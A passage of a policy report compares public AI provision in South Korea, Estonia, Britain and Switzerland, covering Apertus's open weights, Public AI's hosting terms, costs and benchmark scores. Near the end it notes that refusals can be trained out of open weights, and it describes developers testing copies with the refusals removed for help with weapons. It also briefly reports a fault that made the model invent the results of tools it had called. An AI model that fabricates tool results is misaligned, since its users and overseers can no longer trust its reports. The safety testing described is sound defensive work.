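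Others doubt that the project is the best use of the money. One industry official told Jang that putting Korean models into portals and apps people already use would be cheaper and more effective. KT and Kakao are partly doing this. The National Assembly's budget office has said the project overlaps with two other public AI services, including one that the interior ministry runs with Naver and Kakao. Jang also reports concern that a free national service will take customers from companies that sell AI subscriptions.

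The science ministry's AI budget for 2027 stood at about 9.4 trillion won after the National Assembly's session of 2 December. Kim (2026), in ZDNet Korea's *Industry says buying and using Korean AI matters too*, quotes industry and academic figures who want the government to buy Korean AI as well, because they think what is missing is demand. AI for All is meant to create demand from the public, so its results will show whether Koreans choose domestic models when price is not an obstacle.

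### Buying subscriptions instead

Most governments that Jang compares with South Korea offer narrower services. Britain's GOV.UK Chat answers questions about benefits, pensions and housing from official information. Singapore's Pair helps civil servants with research and drafting, and India supplies start-ups and researchers with computing at up to 40 per cent below the usual cost. A narrow service is much easier to regulate, because an auditor can compare an answer about pensions with the pension rules.

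In 2025, Estonia chose to buy commercial chatbot accounts for its schools. Its AI Leap programme planned to give ChatGPT Edu to about 20,000 pupils at first. The same year, Britain's technology secretary and OpenAI's chief executive discussed a deal to give every UK resident ChatGPT Plus. Press reports put the cost at up to £2 billion, and the government did not pursue the deal.

The British deal would have cost about £29 per resident. South Korea's 250 billion won comes to less than £3 per resident, but it pays for enough capacity to serve only about a fifth of the population on any given day. The British deal would also have included some of the best models on the market, whereas Bae rates his service about 10 per cent below them.

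The two approaches carry different financial risks. With subscriptions, the state usually pays for each account, so it wastes money on people who never log in unless the contract counts only active users. If people use their accounts heavily, the supplier bears the cost or enforces its own limits. With rented chips, the state pays for the machines whether or not people use them, and a popular service runs short of computing capacity. Take-up therefore matters in both cases, and daily use will measure it better than registrations, because KakaoTalk can put the service in front of nearly everyone even if they don't find it useful.

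A small country that buys subscriptions has little power to change the supplier's standard terms. South Korea chose among six domestic applicants and gave them chips they wanted, so it could ask for much more. It still depends on foreign companies because the service runs mainly on Nvidia's chips, although the KT and Kakao consortia include the Korean chip designers Rebellions and FuriosaAI. If Nvidia's prices rise, the government will have to pay more or serve fewer people.

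## Switzerland's Apertus: open weights instead of a duty to serve

South Korea's operators manage queues and can close accounts, so the ministry has to decide how they must treat people. Swiss public institutions avoided most of these decisions by publishing the weights of their model, Apertus, for anyone to download and run.

### What Switzerland published

ETH Zurich and EPFL, the country's two federal technical universities, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. They trained it on Alps, a public research supercomputer, using up to 4,096 chips at once. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, both trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages. About 40 per cent of the text was in languages other than English. The developers used only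 openly available text and left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even if an older crawl had already copied the site.

Version 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026. It accepts images and speech, can reason step by step before it answers, and handles four times as much text at once. The developers also published the training code, the data recipes and a charter of the values they trained the model to follow. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change, share or sell the model.

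By September 2026 people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* Downloads are a poor measure of use, and the project's community lead knew of only about 70 outside organisations running the model.

### How publication changes the duties

An access duty would add almost nothing for Apertus, because the licence lets anyone who has a copy give it to others. Users must accept an acceptable-use policy before they download the official files, so the publisher could in theory turn somebody away, but that person could get a copy from someone else.

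Running the model locally protects users from officials as well as from companies. CSCS (2026) reports that Bajour, an online newspaper in Basel, runs Apertus on its own equipment and has built a tool that searches years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who contradict themselves. If the canton disliked the results, it could not cut off Bajour's access by closing an account. Local use also keeps prompts confidential without a law like the one that protects sealed letters. The canton of Ticino chose Apertus to translate administrative documents partly for this reason, and its migration office, which handles personal papers in many languages, benefits the most.

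The model file is free, so there is no tariff to regulate. Everyone also gets the same file, although *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 organisations received the new weights a month before the release. Their engineers found faults, including one that made the model invent the results of a tool it had called. But a month's head start is valuable to a company that sells services based on the model, just as early access from a private supplier is. The developers could keep the benefit of early testing and reduce the unfairness by publishing the conditions for joining the test group.

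Everyone can download the same Apertus model, but it will probably give worse answers in most of its languages. The training that teaches it to follow instructions and reason concentrates on a few dozen languages and largely leaves out the other 1,700 or so. Users of a closed model can only complain about such a gap, whereas open weights let people retrain the model themselves. AI Singapore did this for Southeast Asian languages, though few language communities have the necessary engineers.

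### From a file to a service

The larger Apertus model takes up about 130 gigabytes. Engineers have compressed it enough to run on a single graphics card with 96 gigabytes of memory, but such a card costs thousands of dollars. The smaller version runs on much cheaper machines. Most people will never install either version, so they can use Apertus only if somebody else runs it. The rector of the United Nations University makes this point in his foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026). He adds that no AI system has yet been formally recognized as a digital public good, a label for open technology that supports development.

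Questions about equal treatment also apply to hosts. Xu and colleagues sent the same simulated work to five outside hosts and their own servers. Replies of the same length took from 1.9 seconds on the fastest to 4.3 on the slowest. The researchers could not compare answer quality because several hosts did not offer the type of connection that most of the tests need. If a host compressed the model too heavily, its users would therefore have no easy way to find out.

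### The Public AI Inference Utility

The best-known free host is the Public AI Inference Utility, which opened on the day Apertus came out. Inference means running a model. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) calls the organisation the official international deployer of Apertus. The organisation has also hosted public models from Singapore and Spain, and EuroLLM, a European public model.

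Public AI operates through Metagov, an American nonprofit, and is not a Swiss public body. Its *About us* page lists Mozilla, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Cultural Innovation as funders. Companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Intel and Exoscale have contributed computing, as have public centres in Germany and Australia. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) says that donated computing and advertising subsidies supported free access, and that the team hoped for long-term money from states and institutions.

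Anyone can chat with the smaller Apertus without logging in, and people with an account can use the larger one. Developers can send 100 requests a minute for free, which is plenty for a small charity's app. Public AI's *Plans & Rate Limits* lists a limit of 200 for anyone who donates, and 300 or 10,000 for those who contact the team. The condition for the donor limit is published, and anyone with a little money can meet it. The higher limits are harder to defend by railway standards, because the list gives no conditions for getting them.

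The team compares its service to a water or electricity supply, but calling it a utility creates no legal duty. Under Public AI's *Terms and Privacy*, it may refuse anyone "for any reason at any time", and it may change or end the service without liability. It promises no minimum level of service and accepts only adults. The "Enforcement and Appeals" section contains no appeal procedure. The terms also forbid political campaigning and lobbying, which might stop a resident from drafting a letter to her councillor about a reservoir. A city electricity department with such terms would lose in court, but no utility commission oversees Public AI and no statute obliges it to serve. A lawyer might argue that it has a duty to serve because it holds itself out to the public, as an innkeeper does, but the terms reserve its right to choose its users, which would be a strong answer.

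Users have less privacy than the team's early description suggested. In 2025 the team wrote that it did not share prompts by default. Unless users opt out, the current terms let it give vetted academic researchers raw copies of its database, which may include names, email addresses and conversations, though elsewhere in the same document it promises to share individual chats only with people's consent. The team does warn users that this is a research service run by a small nonprofit, and asks them not to enter sensitive data.

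The organisation runs on donations, so a government that relied on it for universal access would be relying on a few technology companies and foundations to keep donating.

### Who should pay for hosting?

Tan, Vincent and colleagues argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2026; first released in July 2025) that public money must pay for hosting and later improving AI models, as well as training them. Joshua Tan, the lead author, also heads product work at Public AI, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument should still be judged on its merits.

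Traditional free software costs almost nothing to distribute, and volunteers can improve it on ordinary computers, but a large model needs expensive chips for as long as people use it. Tan and colleagues compare such a model to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue is so large that nobody can find anything without hiring a private guide. They also point out that hosts learn from users' questions and corrections. If private companies host the model, public developers lose information they need to improve the next version. This is a good reason for public hosting, though learning from users' conversations conflicts with confidentiality unless they agree to share them.

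Critics reply that commercial hosts already run open models cheaply. Tan and colleagues answer that such access can disappear, citing Meta's licence for its Llama models, which Meta can revoke. But nobody can revoke Apertus's Apache licence for copies already released, and if one host closes, a customer can move to another host of the same model. Commercial hosting therefore seems good enough for customers who can pay. The case for public money depends on those who can't, and on services, such as a benefits helpline, that somebody needs to guarantee.

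Public AI's *Behind the scenes* (2026) describes a launch plan for 24 chips in Zurich, sized for about 2,500 simultaneous users and costing about $124,000 in AWS credits over three months. If 1 per cent of Switzerland's nine million residents used the service at the busiest moment, it would have to serve 90,000 people at once, or 36 times as many. Scaling up the plan in proportion would cost roughly $18 million a year.

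The AWS credits work out to about $2.40 per chip-hour. At that price, the 9 million chip-hours allocated to the Apertus 1.5 project on Alps would cost about $21 million. Both figures are rough, because the 2,500 users were a planning target and Alps has newer chips that would cost more to rent. But they suggest that one year of national hosting could cost nearly as much as the computing for a major update, and hosting costs recur every year.

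Some people also expect public AI to be slow and prone to capture by special interests. Tan and colleagues reply that governments could fund nonprofits instead of running everything themselves. A government that funded Public AI could require better terms in return, such as a duty to accept every resident, notice before closing an account and a working appeals process.

### Public computing for chosen groups

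Switzerland already has public machines that can run Apertus, but Public AI notes that national supercomputing centres are not set up to serve the public around the clock. When version 1.5 came out, CSCS launched its own hosting service for its existing users and, by extension, Swiss academics. Other taxpayers cannot use the service, although they help to pay for the Alps supercomputer.

Other countries restrict public computing in similar ways. America's National Deep Inference Fabric lets researchers experiment on the inner workings of open models without owning the hardware. EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing programme, awards machine time to selected projects. One of them, OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 institutions, has more than 10 million chip-hours on four supercomputers.

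Choosing among projects makes sense for training, because a training run needs a great deal of computing at once. If a centre divided its machine equally among a thousand applicants, none could train a large model. Tan and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem in Europe, where separate projects for separate languages split the available computing so finely that none could build a frontier model. Equal treatment here has to mean judging every applicant by the same published criteria, not giving each the same share. Swissinfo reports that Apertus uses a significant part of Switzerland's public AI computing, and the project's community lead acknowledges a debate about that.

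The way supercomputer time is allocated also suits research better than a public service. The Apertus 1.5 team's reservation on Alps grew from about 150 to 600 four-chip nodes. Then another project needed the whole machine for about two weeks, and the Apertus training continued only on nights and weekends. Training can be delayed like this, but a public service would have users who can't wait, such as a tenant with an eviction hearing the next morning. To serve the public, a centre would need to set aside some chips that no research project could claim.

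### How far behind is Apertus?

Xu and colleagues compare Apertus with other downloadable models, including Google's Gemma 4, which has less than half as many parameters as the larger Apertus model. These scores are percentages, measured with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

| Test | Apertus 1.0 (70B) | Apertus 1.5 (70B) | Gemma 4 (31B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 90.5 |
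| Advanced science (GPQA) | 28.1 | 32.1 | 72.1 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 34.4 | 64.0 | 96.4 |
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 92.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 90.9 |
| Questions about Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.3 | 69.8 | 77.8 |

Version 1.5 improved on every test and nearly caught up at following instructions. But on the science test, it scores barely above the 25 per cent or so expected from guessing. It trails Gemma even on questions about Switzerland. On a separate test of short factual questions, the larger model gave a false answer about 60 per cent of the time, slightly more often than its predecessor.

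Gemma 4 is not a frontier model, so Apertus trails the strongest private models by more than these figures show. The head of language processing at Artificialy, a Swiss AI company, told Swissinfo that Apertus 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models at its launch. That is one person's estimate, but his company sells services built on Apertus and has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested version 1.5 in a chatbot for the city's residents. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* (2026) compares it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family. Swissinfo reports that Liip found the gap to commercial models narrower than before, but that Apertus still strayed too often from the sources it was given. Liip has not used it in any client project.

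The strict rules on training data, which some users blame for the gap, probably matter, but openness alone does not explain it. OLMo 3.1, another model with published data and code, has 32 billion parameters and scored 79.6 per cent on the same mathematics test. With reasoning switched on, it scored 78.8 per cent on a harder mathematics competition, compared with 21.7 per cent for Apertus. Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* points out that OLMo's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, is a nonprofit outside public control that relies on Google and Nvidia for computing. Apertus did better than OLMo on the Swiss questions, which reflects its developers' priorities.

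The gap matters much less for some public work. The small Apertus came within 0.6 points of Gemma 4 on automatic scores for translating Swiss government texts, in all twelve language pairs, so Ticino's translators lose little by choosing it. The gap would matter more for a Swiss-run general assistant, because many residents already use much better ones.

A public host could also close much of the gap by running Gemma or another private company's open-weight model. But it would lose Apertus's documented training data and depend on a foreign company to keep publishing new versions. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says Apertus is meant to be a trustworthy base that organisations can build on, not a competitor to private frontier models.

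### Weights cannot be recalled

Unlike a power company, which can disconnect a dangerous appliance, the Swiss developers cannot switch off a copy of Apertus on someone else's computer. The download form gives them a way to tell users about updates, but they can't make anyone install one, so faulty versions can stay in use for years.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection either, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Xu and colleagues therefore removed the refusals from test copies before release and checked how much the copies could help with tasks such as building weapons. A single serious and likely danger could have stopped the release. They conclude that Apertus's limited ability is the main defence against its misuse.

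That defence weakens as the model improves. Ibrahim (2026), in *Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web*, warns that criminals could use open models such as Apertus for cyberattacks. If a future Apertus matched the security models that Anthropic and OpenAI offer only to approved users, publishing it would permanently give everyone those capabilities.

A state with such a model could publish a weaker version and run the full one on its own servers for approved users. It could release the full weights later, once attackers could get the same abilities elsewhere and publication would add little danger. Until then, the state would be an operator again and would need fair rules for deciding whom to serve.
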